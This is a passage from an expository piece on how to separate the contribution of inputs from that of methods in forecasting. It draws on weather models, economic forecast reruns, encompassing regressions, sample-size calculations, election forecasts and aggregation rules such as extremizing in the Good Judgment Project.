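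The design has two other limits. Nobody ran the European model from US conditions or the US operational model from European ones, so we can't calculate the interaction between model and starting conditions. The starting conditions are also partly a product of the model. Each centre takes a short forecast from its own model and corrects it with observations, so some of the credit assigned to European inputs may belong to the European model. The same problem arises when experts see a model's output before they give their estimates.

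A later project kept the inputs fixed and varied only the method. *Skill of Medium-Range Forecast Models Using the Same Initial Conditions* (Magnusson, Ackerley and colleagues, 2022) compared ten-day forecasts from seven models for 122 dates, with every model given the same starting conditions on each date. This is a good way to rank models, but it can't show how much any of them would improve with better starting conditions.

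### Rerunning economic models with the actual inputs

Economic forecasters use models that take some variables, such as oil prices or government spending, as given. They have to guess the future values of these variables, and they usually also adjust the model's equations by hand. Once the outcome is known, an analyst can rerun the model with the variables' actual values, with or without the adjustments.

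Fildes and Stekler (1999), in *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, describe how to split the error of a published forecast in this way. Write f(X, A) for the model's forecast with the actual outside values X and the forecaster's adjustments A, and f(X, 0) for the forecast without adjustments. If the forecaster's guesses were X̂, the published forecast was f(X̂, A). For an outcome *Y*, the error is

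Y − f(X̂, A) = [Y − f(X, 0)] − [f(X, A) − f(X, 0)] + [f(X, A) − f(X̂, A)].

The first bracket is the error the model would have made with perfect inputs and no adjustments. The second is the effect of the adjustments, and the third is the effect of guessing the outside variables wrongly. The equation always balances, but it swaps the inputs and the adjustments in only one of the possible orders. An analyst could instead measure the effect of the wrong guesses without the adjustments, as f(X, 0) − f(X̂, 0). This gives a different answer if the adjustments change how strongly the model responds to the outside variables.

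This kind of analysis requires unusually complete records. In Britain, the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau archived forecasts together with the assumptions and adjustments behind them. Wallis and Whitley (1991), in *Sources of error in forecasts and expectations*, used the archive to study four independent groups that published forecasts for the UK economy between 1984 and 1988. The published forecasts were usually more accurate than the models alone, even when the models were given the actual values of the outside variables. The forecasters' adjustments contributed substantially to accuracy, and a good part of that contribution came from bringing the model into line with the economy at the start of the forecast period. Much of the credit for the groups' accuracy therefore belongs to an input, the forecasters' judgement, rather than to their equations.

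US economists had made similar divisions earlier. *The Decomposition of Forecasting Error* sets out a method for tracing the errors of two US models to individual equations, to the forecasters' adjustments and to wrong guesses about outside variables.

Fildes and Stekler report that forecasts often became less accurate in studies that replaced the forecasters' guesses about inputs with the actual values. One reason is that two errors can cancel. Suppose a 10% rise in oil prices adds 1 percentage point to inflation, but a model wrongly adds 2 points. A forecaster who expects oil to rise by only 5% will get 1 point from the model. If oil then rises by 10%, the published forecast is exactly right, and a rerun with the correct oil price would be 1 point too high. By the definition of credit used so far, the wrong oil forecast earns credit, but only because the model was wrong in the opposite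 direction, so the benefit will disappear if someone corrects the model.

The cancellation may be deliberate. According to Fildes and Stekler, model builders use their assumptions about outside variables to steer the forecast towards a result they find believable. They may, for example, assume a low oil price mainly to bring down an implausibly high inflation forecast, and replacing that price with the true one removes the correction. Fildes and Stekler conclude that an analyst can't fully separate a model's error from the judgement of the people who run it.

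Reruns can still explain much of a forecast's error when the outside variables change sharply. The Bank of England's staff reran its August 2021 forecast, which had missed most of the inflation that followed the pandemic. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inflation at its peak in late 2022 was 8.2 percentage points higher than forecast. The actual values of the outside variables accounted for 5.7 of these points, including 3.9 from energy prices and 1.9 from other global prices. GDP in late 2023 was 1.9% lower than forecast, and the outside variables accounted for 1.6 points of that shortfall.

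The figures for GDP are harder to interpret, because the model treated the Bank's interest rate as an outside variable. By late 2024, higher interest rates had lowered GDP by as much as 2.3% relative to the forecast, according to the model. But the Bank sets that rate in response to inflation, so part of this shock resulted from inflation that the forecast had missed. The staff also warn that another model would divide the errors differently.

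Reruns of this kind compare the forecaster with somebody who knew the future. They can show that most of a miss came from energy prices, but not that anyone could have predicted those prices. To assess the forecaster, the analyst should also rerun the model with the best energy forecast available at the time. Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, show mathematically that even when the forecaster knows the future values of the outside variables, a model that fitted the past correctly can still fail if the economy starts to respond differently.

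### Forecast value added

Businesses use a simpler test to decide which parts of their forecasting process are worth paying for. Gilliland (2013), in *FVA*, defines forecast value added as how much one step or participant in the process changes a performance measure. A company records three forecasts for every product: a naive one that repeats the latest sales figure, the one from its software, and the final one after managers have adjusted it. It then compares all three with actual sales.

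Gilliland's illustration uses the mean absolute percentage error, the average miss as a percentage of actual sales. The naive forecast misses by 50%, the software by 40% and the final forecast by 42%, so the software adds 10 points of value and the managers subtract 2. Gilliland also cites an analysis at the consumer goods company Newell Rubbermaid, where the software added 5 points and the managers again subtracted 2.

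This report shows how much managers improve or worsen the software's forecast, but not what they would have done to the naive one. Managers who make a good statistical forecast 2 points worse might improve a naive forecast considerably, and a company that wanted to stop paying for the software would need to know whether they do. It could find out by asking the managers to adjust naive forecasts for a sample of products.

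The largest studies of such adjustments find a mixed record. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies and found that adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. Those three were manufacturers of medicines, food and cleaning products, and the fourth was a retailer. An earlier paper from the same project, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives the manufacturers' errors before and after adjustment:

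| Error as a percentage of actual sales | Software | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustments, mean | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Upward adjustments, median | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Downward adjustments, mean | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| Downward adjustments, median | 20.7 | 15.7 |

Downward adjustments reduced both the mean and the median error. Upward adjustments made the mean error much worse but the median error slightly better, probably because a minority of them were far too large. An analyst could therefore credit or blame the people who raised the forecasts, depending on which measure the analyst used.

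Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, report that the manufacturers' adjustments produced an improvement of 3.6 percentage points, and that banning upward adjustments would have raised it to more than 20. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average over all the adjusted forecasts and the second is an average over the downward adjustments alone. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, the benefit of the downward adjustments is about 9 points. That is still a large gain from a simple rule, although few companies could forbid their staff to raise a forecast before a sales promotion.

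The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that its staff were often estimating how much stock the shop would need so that it would rarely run out, which is naturally higher than expected sales. The software was forecasting sales, so comparing its errors with the staff's couldn't show which was better at either task.

Managers should get credit for their adjustments when they use information that the software lacks, such as the date of a promotion. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, found only weak evidence that they do, based on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products, and the forecasters often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. The contrast with the UK economic models suggests that adjustments helped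 most where the underlying models had faults that the forecasters could see.

### Ascher on core assumptions

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher compared decades of US forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what happened. Ascher concluded that accuracy depended mainly on the forecasters' core assumptions, such as the future birth rate in a population forecast. Forecasters mostly used their methods to work out the consequences of those assumptions. More sophisticated methods did not reliably produce better forecasts, while more recent forecasts tended to be better because their assumptions were more up to date. Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for the habit of keeping an outdated assumption, as when population forecasters kept assuming the low birth rates of the 1930s and missed the baby boom.

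Simple arithmetic shows why this is plausible for long-range forecasts. A population that grows by 1% a year will be 34.8% larger after 30 years. If a forecaster switches to a formula in which growth compounds continuously, the answer becomes 35.0%. If the forecaster keeps the original formula but assumes growth of 1.5%, it becomes 56.3%. But such a comparison can easily favour one side. Here the assumption was bound to matter more, because the two growth rates differ far more than the two formulas do.

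Ascher's evidence has the same weakness. Ascher compared forecasts that different people had already published, and did not run one forecaster's assumptions through another's model. If most of the available methods were about equally good, the choice between them would make little difference, as with the weather models. The line between an assumption and a method is also not always clear. The assumption that birth rates will stay constant is an input, but a model in which birth rates cannot change has the same effect.

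The economic reruns support Ascher only in part. Correct values for the outside variables would have removed more than two thirds of the Bank of England's largest error in forecasting inflation, but in many earlier studies they made the forecasts worse. But core assumptions can include beliefs about how the economy works, which those reruns left unchanged. Two decades after Ascher, Fildes and Stekler observed that nobody had yet investigated the core assumptions that lead most forecasters to make the same kinds of mistake.

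### Tuned rules and inputs that do not fit

A swap can be unfair to a method tuned to a particular panel. Take a rule that extremizes with *a* = 2.5, which turns a forecast of 80% into 97%. If a cautious panel says 80% about events that happen 97% of the time, the rule cuts the panel's Brier score from 0.058 to 0.029. If a well-calibrated panel says 80% about events that happen 80% of the time, the same rule worsens the score from 0.160 to 0.189. The second result shows only that 2.5 is the wrong setting for the calibrated panel. The right setting is 1, which leaves the forecasts unchanged.

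The analyst should therefore run the swap twice, once with the old setting and once after retuning the rule for the new panel on separate questions. Suppose that, in the first example, retuning improves the tuned rule's score with weak inputs from 0.18 to 0.16. The method's gain with weak inputs is then 0.04, the interaction shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01, and the method's Shapley share rises from 0.035 to 0.045. The run with the old setting shows what would happen if the panel changed tomorrow and the rule stayed the same. The retuned run better shows what the rule can do when properly tuned.

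Other swaps require converting the inputs first. A game-theoretic model may need each party's influence and preferred outcome, while an average needs probabilities. The weather researchers couldn't exchange everything either. When the GFDL model started from European conditions, it still took its land-surface values from the US centre, and its rain forecasts had an unusually large bias for the first six hours. Magnusson and his co-authors expected the borrowed land values to have little effect on the upper-air forecasts they were studying. Those values could have had a large effect on forecasts of ground-level temperature, though.

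Analysts usually ask the same human experts for both kinds of input. This keeps the experts fixed but not their numbers, so the method now includes how the analyst questions them. As with the doctors in the Hodgkin's disease study, a gain may come from asking for details instead of an overall opinion, so the comparison should also include the equal-weight sum of the detailed judgements.

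## Test whether the output adds information, and whether the record is long enough

Outsiders often can't run a swap test, because a company keeps its model secret or nobody kept the old software. If they have the inputs and the published forecasts for enough past questions, they can use a regression to check whether the published forecasts help predict the outcomes beyond what the inputs alone predict. Detecting a small improvement takes hundreds of independent questions.

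### The encompassing regression

Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, compare two forecasts by regressing the actual values on both at once. If the first forecast is a panel's simple average and the second is the published forecast, the equation is

outcome = α + β × (simple average) + γ × (published forecast) + error.

The analyst estimates the coefficients from past questions and reads β and γ together.

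- If only γ is clearly different from zero, the published forecast contains whatever was useful in the average, and something more. Economists say that it *encompasses* the average.
- If only β is clearly different from zero, the published forecast adds nothing to the average.
- If both are, each forecast contains something that the other lacks, and a weighted combination should do better than either.
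- If neither is, both forecasts may be useless, or they may be so alike that the regression can't separate their effects.

Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed a version that regresses one forecast's error on the other forecast. If the published forecast helps explain the average's errors but the average doesn't help explain the published forecast's errors, the published forecast encompasses the average. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* runs both versions on 112 quarters of artificial data. In the joint regression, the first forecast gets a coefficient of 0.01 and the second gets 0.85, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.03. In the error regressions, the second forecast helps explain the first one's errors, but the first doesn't help explain the second's. Both versions therefore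 indicate that the second forecast encompasses the first.

A forecast calculated entirely from the experts' answers contains only information from those answers, but it can keep information that their average loses, for example by giving more weight to the better experts. A clearly positive γ is therefore evidence that the method adds information, unless the modeller also adjusted the forecasts by hand, which could raise γ.

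Fair (2018), in *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, used this regression to test a method. DSGE models are large economic models that apply a theory of how households and firms behave to past values of GDP, prices and other variables. Fair compared four sets of DSGE forecasts with forecasts from simple equations that used only past values. For real GDP, the DSGE forecasts contained information that the simple ones lacked, and the simple ones added little in return. For the price level, the simple forecasts contained information that the DSGE ones lacked. The DSGE forecasts added nothing in two of the four sets and had negative coefficients in the other two. The results therefore support crediting the theory for the growth forecasts but not for the price forecasts. Even the credit for growth may be a little too generous, because the modellers may have designed the models with some knowledge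 of the period they were forecasting.

A good forecast can get a negative coefficient when it is compared with one made later. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, compared a survey of professional forecasters with the forecasts of two commercial firms. For growth one quarter ahead, the survey did best and the firms got negative coefficients. But the survey took place later in the quarter, when more news was available. Suppose that only a third of the people surveyed used that news. The survey average then reflects all the old information and a third of the news, while a firm's forecast reflects only the old information. The best combination is three times the survey minus twice the firm's forecast, because this restores the news to its full weight. The firm gets a coefficient of −2 even if it made perfect use of what it knew. To compare a panel with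 a model, an analyst should therefore use forecasts made on the same date.

A model can also appear to do worse than its own inputs. In *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation*, Fair and Shiller (1987) tested a model's forecast against a few of the variables that went into it. The regression weights on those variables were fitted to outcomes that were already known, whereas the model's weights were estimated beforehand. So even a model with the right structure can get a coefficient of zero. If the model's coefficient is clearly positive even so, the model is combining a wider set of information usefully. Fair and Shiller found this for Fair's own model of the US economy.

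### Probabilities and recalibration

For yes-or-no events, the analyst can run a logistic regression on log odds:

log odds of the event = α + β × (log odds of the input) + γ × (log odds of the output).

Clements and Harvey (2010) developed encompassing tests for the Brier and log scores in *Forecast encompassing tests and probability forecasts*. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) used a method closely related to the logistic regression and found that its new recession forecasts contained information that a standard benchmark lacked, while the benchmark added nothing to them.

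This regression doesn't measure the benefit of recalibration. Extremizing with power *a* multiplies the log odds by *a*, so the extremized log odds are an exact multiple of the original ones and the regression can't estimate separate coefficients for the two. In the previous section, a rule with *a* = 2.5 halved a cautious panel's Brier score. The regression would show no added information from that rule, because its coefficient on the panel's log odds can do the same rescaling. But a client who had only the panel's raw forecasts would have been much worse off without the rule, so the analyst should report the difference in scores as well as the regression.

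### The gain in log-likelihood

When the input and output are very similar, β and γ are unstable, because small changes in the data move weight from one to the other. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) split the questions in a large set of AI forecasts into random halves and ranked the forecasters on each half. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 when based on the Brier score, but only 0.22 when based on γ.

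The improvement in fit is a more stable measure. The analyst fits one logistic regression with only the input and another with both the input and the output. The log-likelihood gain is the second regression's average log score minus the first's. A gain of 0.01 means that adding the output raises the probability assigned to the actual outcome by about 1% on a typical question, for instance from 50% to 50.5%. The gain doesn't depend on how the regression divides credit for information the two forecasts share. The measure still works better for groups than for individuals. Vaticinus Research found it no more reliable than γ for ranking single forecasters.

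Adding a variable to a regression never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, even if the variable is a list of random numbers, so the gain is biased upward. If the output is useless and there are *N* independent questions, 2*N* times the gain approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. The expected gain from a useless forecast is therefore

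1/(2N),

or 0.01 with 50 questions and 0.002 with 250. Subtracting this amount removes most of the bias. To be significant at the 5% level, the gain before subtraction must exceed 3.84/(2*N*). Suppose that a formula shows a gain of 0.012 over 100 questions. The corrected gain is 0.007, and the original 0.012 is well below the threshold of 0.019, so it could easily be luck.

The correction matters most when the groups being compared answered different numbers of questions. In Vaticinus Research's data, the newest AI models had answered the fewest resolved questions, so the uncorrected gains were biased in their favor. An alternative is to fit both equations on half of the questions, compare them on the other half, and then swap the halves. This avoids the bias, but each half must have enough questions to fit both equations.

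### Subtracting the input's score

A simpler measure is a forecaster's *edge*, the input's average Brier score minus the forecaster's. It looks as if it should reward people who know something that the input doesn't, but it can't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions. Let *R* be the input's score, and let S₁ and S₂ be the scores of two forecasters. Then

(R − S₁) − (R − S₂) = S₂ − S₁.

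*R* cancels, so whoever has the lower Brier score always has the larger edge.

The sign of the edge is still useful because it shows whether a forecaster did better than copying the market price. If the price has a Brier score of 0.12 and three forecasters score 0.10, 0.13 and 0.15, their edges are 0.02, −0.01 and −0.03, so only the first did better. But the second may have copied the price with small mistakes, while the third knew something new but was overconfident. The log-likelihood gain may reveal this difference, which the Brier scores and edges cannot show.

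If forecasters choose their own questions, their ranking by Brier score can differ from their ranking by edge over the market price simply because some chose harder questions. Suppose Ana scores 0.22 on questions where the price scores 0.25, and Ben scores 0.04 on questions where it scores 0.05. Ana has the larger edge, but Ben has the better Brier score. Vaticinus Research found a correlation of only 0.36 between the two rankings among 23 expert human forecasters who had answered different sets of questions. After it adjusted for the difficulty of each question, the rankings were identical.

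A similar cancellation makes it possible to compare forecasters without knowing the true probabilities. If an event has a true probability *q* and somebody forecasts *p*, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part is the same for everyone who answers the question. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) points out that the difference between two people's scores on the same questions therefore shows, apart from luck, who was closer to the true probabilities.

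### Experts who have seen the model's forecast

All these tests require inputs that don't already contain the output. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do Experts incorporate Statistical Model Forecasts and should they?*, studied a pharmaceutical company where the inputs did contain it. Each month, the company's software forecast sales from past sales alone. The head office sent these forecasts to managers in 36 countries, who then made their own forecasts. The data covered 1,167 products and several forecast horizons, or 7,250 series.

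Suppose a manager starts from the software's forecast and improves it slightly. An encompassing regression may then make the software's forecast look redundant, even though most of the manager's forecast came from it. If the manager copies the software's forecast unchanged, the regression can't separate the two.

Legerstee and colleagues tried to measure how much the managers relied on the software, using the equation

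manager's forecast = α + β × (software's forecast) + intuition,

where *intuition* is everything else that influenced the manager. An ordinary regression can give the wrong answer here. A manager who never opens the software's forecast but looks at the same past sales may produce similar numbers, and the regression would mistake this for copying. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences the software's forecast but should have no other connection with the manager's. They chose the software's latest known error. It was an imperfect choice, because in about 40% of the series it had a correlation stronger than 0.3, positive or negative, with the part of the manager's forecast that the equation left unexplained.

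In about 37% of the series, the managers' forecasts probably moved one-for-one with the software's. Hardly any managers seemed to ignore the software completely, although half of those who answered an earlier questionnaire had said they didn't rely on it. The evidence on whether the managers' intuition helped is contradictory. Their intuition met the mathematical condition for improving accuracy in only 13% of the series, but a regression across all the series implied that it helped in 77%.

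An analyst with both sets of forecasts can regress sales on the software's forecast and the manager's adjustment to it. The coefficient on the adjustment shows whether the manager improved on the software's forecast after seeing it. To learn what the manager would have forecast without the software, someone has to ask before the manager sees the software's forecast.

### How many questions it takes

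Suppose that one forecast really is better than another by δ points of Brier score per question, and that the score difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of σ. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the edge, the number of independent questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² = 7.84 × σ² / δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation for comparing two AI models on the same test. With an edge of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.10, *n* = 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 784.

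The standard deviation depends mainly on how far apart the forecasts are. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that if two people's probabilities typically differ by 0.10, luck contributes a standard deviation of at most 0.10 per question. Somebody who always reported the true probability would have an expected Brier score 0.01 better than somebody who was typically 10 percentage points off. So it could take 784 questions to tell them apart.

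| True edge in Brier score | Questions needed if σ = 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,136 |
| 0.01 | 784 |
| 0.02 | 196 |
| 0.05 | 32 |

The method in the earlier ladder of baselines improved on the simple average by 0.005, so showing that it was better could take more than 3,000 questions. If its forecasts were typically only 0.05 from the average, the standard deviation would be at most 0.05, and 784 questions would be enough.

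These numbers apply only if both forecasters answered the same questions. If they answered separate sets, and each person's scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, detecting an edge of 0.01 would take 6,272 questions per forecaster.

A short record can also exaggerate an edge. If the score difference per question has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.01. A true edge of 0.01 then has about a 17% chance of reaching significance, which requires a measured edge of at least 0.0196, nearly twice the true one. A vendor who advertises only significant results from records of this length will therefore overstate the edge. Forecasting contests are often decided by smaller margins. *Who has the best probabilities?* describes a contest on the 64 matches of a football World Cup that was won by 0.002.

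### Correlated questions

Will a country's president resign this year? Will the finance minister resign? Will the currency fall by a fifth? One crisis could settle all three questions, so a forecaster who foresaw it would look right three times. If questions come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

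independent ones. With groups of eight and a correlation of 0.3, 784 questions are worth about 253. The analyst would need about 2,430 to get the intended power.

Daily updates to a forecast of the same event are even more closely related, and counting each one separately can make a record of 20 events look like one of 2,000. Overlapping periods cause a milder version of this problem. Two forecasts of growth over the next four quarters, made one quarter apart, share three quarters, and Fair and Shiller adjusted their standard errors for this. For political questions, a simple precaution is to average the score differences within each crisis or election and treat each average as one observation.

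### Many methods, and rules chosen afterwards

An analyst who tests 20 useless formulas at the 5% level has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, if the tests are independent. Variants of the same formula usually make similar errors, which lowers the chance, but it can still be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 20 formulas would then have to pass at the 0.25% level, and detecting an edge of 0.01 would take about 1,490 questions instead of 784. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, also describes tests that compare many forecasts at once.

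The correction works only if the analyst counts every formula anyone tried, including those abandoned after a quick look at the results. Usually nobody has a list of the abandoned ones. The same applies to choices about the score, the period and which questions to leave out.

Choosing a formula after the outcomes are known can make even a worthless method look perfect. A model with as many adjustable settings as past outcomes can reproduce every outcome exactly, and an encompassing regression will then give it a coefficient of 1. Fair and Shiller guarded against this by using a version of the Fair model that already existed in 1976 and re-estimating it for each later quarter using only earlier data. An analyst can do the same by writing down the formula and then scoring it only on questions that resolve later. If that would take too long, the next best option is to tune the formula on some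 of the old questions and test it on the others. Related questions should stay in the same group, or the tuning will use information about the test answers. Even then, a person who remembers how the old questions turned out may have designed the formula to fit them.

### US presidential elections

Forecasts of US presidential elections have almost all of these problems. The elections happen once every four years, the states tend to swing together, and most forecasters start from the same polls.

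According to *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), a model that starts from a polling average has to widen the range of possible results and sometimes shift its centre, because opinion can change before election day and even the final polls can be wrong. The polls still supply most of the information. In Gelman (2024), *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, G. Elliott Morris of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight says that pollsters set the forecasters' baseline accuracy and that a model can hardly overcome a bias in the polls. The same article cites Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien's finding that betting-market prices add nothing to election forecasts once polls are available.

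Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated how long it would take to identify the better of two forecasters. They first compared a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly, as FiveThirtyEight did in its first four, with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being tied. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

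Probabilities give more information than simply calling the winner, but similar forecasts are very hard to separate. If the favourite always has an 89% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 89% needs 28 years to have a 95% chance of outscoring one who says 50%, and 2,588 years to have the same chance of outscoring one who says 85%. Showing a statistically significant difference takes even longer. By the sample-size formula above, separating 89% from 85% with 80% power would take about 1,900 elections, or more than 7,000 years.

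State results provide less evidence about a forecaster than their number suggests. If the forecaster's successes in any two states had a correlation of 0.3, 50 states would provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. To get more realistic figures, Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model. They treated that model as correct and calculated how long it would take to distinguish it from four alternatives.

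| Alternative forecast | Years, judged by state probabilities | Years, judged by error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|
| The Cycle | 68 | 2,612 |
| The Economist | 84 | more than 4,000 |
| PredictIt, a betting market | 88 | 176 |
| FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast, reused | 56 | 156 |

The researchers assumed that one of the forecasts was right, so these figures don't show which is best. They also assumed that politics never changes, so the true waiting times are probably longer.

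The statistician Andrew Gelman, who has worked on The Economist's forecasts, replied that the comparison with a coin toss discards too much information. Forecasters predict the margin of victory as well as the winner, and nobody who followed the 1984 or 1996 campaigns would have called them even. Ronald Reagan won by 18 points in 1984, so a forecaster who is usually within a few points of the result would have done far better that year than one who predicted a tie. Grimmer and colleagues answered that a forecaster who started in 1980 and called 85% of winners would have needed until 2028 to stand out from the coin-tosser. That is correct if only the winner counts, but it doesn't address Gelman's point about margins.

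Both sides, Gelman included, accept that there will never be enough elections to rank serious models by accuracy alone. Scoring them on margins rather than winners doesn't solve this problem. Grimmer and colleagues compared forecasts based on polls with forecasts based on the economy and the president's record. From 2008 to 2020, their average errors in the vote share were almost the same, at 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points. The polls did better in the first two elections and worse in the last two.

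The 2024 election added very little evidence. The final forecasts were close to even (*No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up*, 2025). A rival forecast of 52% would have had a Brier score of 0.23 or 0.27, depending on who won, compared with 0.25 for an even forecast.

A better way to assign credit is to test the parts that have longer records. Morris points out that there is far more data on the accuracy of polls than of presidential forecasts. An analyst could also run several models on the same polls for congressional races, which produce hundreds of results each election year. Those results are correlated too, and Grimmer and his co-authors warn that a model that does well in congressional races may not do well in presidential ones.

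## What aggregation rules add when the experts stay the same

Unlike presidential elections, forecasting tournaments and expert panels can supply dozens or hundreds of settled questions, with every expert's answer on file. Researchers can score many aggregation rules on the same set of answers. Because the experts and their answers stay the same, any difference in score comes from the rule or from extra data used to tune it.

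### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of forecasts often does as well as an average with weights that researchers have carefully estimated from past accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, since it seems obvious that better forecasters should get more weight. Much of the explanation, as in Dawes's tasks, is that the estimated weights contain errors.

Suppose two unbiased forecasters make independent errors, with variances of 1.0 and 1.5. If the first gets a weight of *w* and the second gets the rest, the variance of the combined error is

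w² × 1.0 + (1 − w)² × 1.5 = 0.6 + 2.5(w − 0.6)².

The best weight for the first forecaster is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only about 4% higher. An analyst who has to estimate the weight might easily arrive at 0.45 or 0.75, and either gives 0.656, which is worse than equal weights.

The cost of estimation grows with the size of the panel. If the analyst fits weights for *k* experts by regression on *n* past questions, and the errors are normally distributed, the expected squared error exceeds that of the ideal weights by a proportion of

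(k − 1) / (n − k).

For the two forecasters above, estimating the weights beats equal weighting only with more than 26 past questions. With 11 experts and 50 past questions, the penalty for estimating the weights is 26%, so the ideal weights would have to be far better than equal ones to make up for it. The experts' relative skill would also have to stay the same in future.

Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tested whether trimmed means, weights based on past accuracy, regression weights and several other schemes could beat a simple average of the forecasts in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few did for GDP growth and unemployment. More did for inflation, but after allowing for the number of schemes they had tried, the researchers warned against expecting the improvement to last.

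The puzzle is mainly about weights. A rule that extremizes the average has one setting to estimate, however many experts there are, and such rules have a better record than rules that estimate a weight for each expert.

### What the Good Judgment Project changed

The Good Judgment Project changed both its inputs and its method, and it tested several of the changes by random assignment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the project gave some forecasters about 45 minutes of training in probabilistic reasoning, and had some work alone and others in teams. The table shows the average scores of individual forecasters in the second year, on questions open for at least a month. These scores are half the published ones.

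| Brier score (lower is better) | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

The first four rows are a two-by-two test of teamwork and training, two ways to improve the inputs. Teamwork helped in every comparison. Training helped solo forecasters in all three periods but helped teams only in the middle one, perhaps because team members were already correcting each other's mistakes.

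The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because they were selected, put on elite teams and given a flattering title at the same time. Their scores did not fall back toward the average the following year, so luck can't explain much of the lead. But *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists how well they would have done without the title as an open question.

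Tetlock and colleagues also gave rough figures for the separate effects. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for about 10% of the project's advantage over rival research teams. Training improved accuracy by about 10%, and so did working in teams or markets. The extremizing algorithm added 35% over unweighted averaging, more than any of the others. The project's best algorithm beat the plain average of untrained people working alone by 60%. If training, teamwork and extremizing cut the error by 10%, 10% and 35% in turn, they would leave 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 = 53% of it, a 47% improvement. The rest of the 60% presumably came from the superforecasters, weighting and interactions.

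Satopää and colleagues tested the parts of this kind of algorithm. They started from a *probit average*, which works much like average log odds but uses the normal curve for the conversion. They then added up to three modules: one dropped old forecasts, one gave more weight to people who had been accurate and who updated often, and one recalibrated the average by shifting and stretching it. They ran all seven combinations on the same forecasts, tuning each on every question except the one they then scored. Recalibration alone did about as well as any combination that included the other modules.

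Two other comparisons favour recalibration over elaborate weights. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a formula with a single setting on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 events, and it beat several common rules. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner et al. (2014) recalibrated each forecast before averaging the log odds, which improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging. A more complicated version that allowed for differences between forecasters raised the improvement only to 28.2%.

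The choice of aggregation rule can reverse a comparison between groups of forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned the project's forecasters either to trade in a prediction market or to state probabilities in a poll. The market price was more accurate than the plain mean of the poll. But when the researchers dropped old forecasts, weighted people by past accuracy and recalibrated the result, the team polls were more accurate than the market.

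The 30% margin by which superforecasters are widely said to have beaten US intelligence analysts, who had access to classified information, is evidence for the project's best aggregation algorithm, but little evidence about who forecast better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) traced the claim to a study that compared that algorithm with the analysts' internal prediction market. The algorithm used forecasts from ordinary participants as well as superforecasters, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological profile, and then extremized the result. The plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market, and the project's own prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The researchers picked the algorithm after seeing the results, but several others came within 2% of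 it, so that choice probably made little difference.

### When extremizing helps and when it hurts

Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and three forecasters each see one clue that points the right way 70% of the time. All three clues point to "yes", so each forecaster says 70%, and any average of their forecasts is also 70%.

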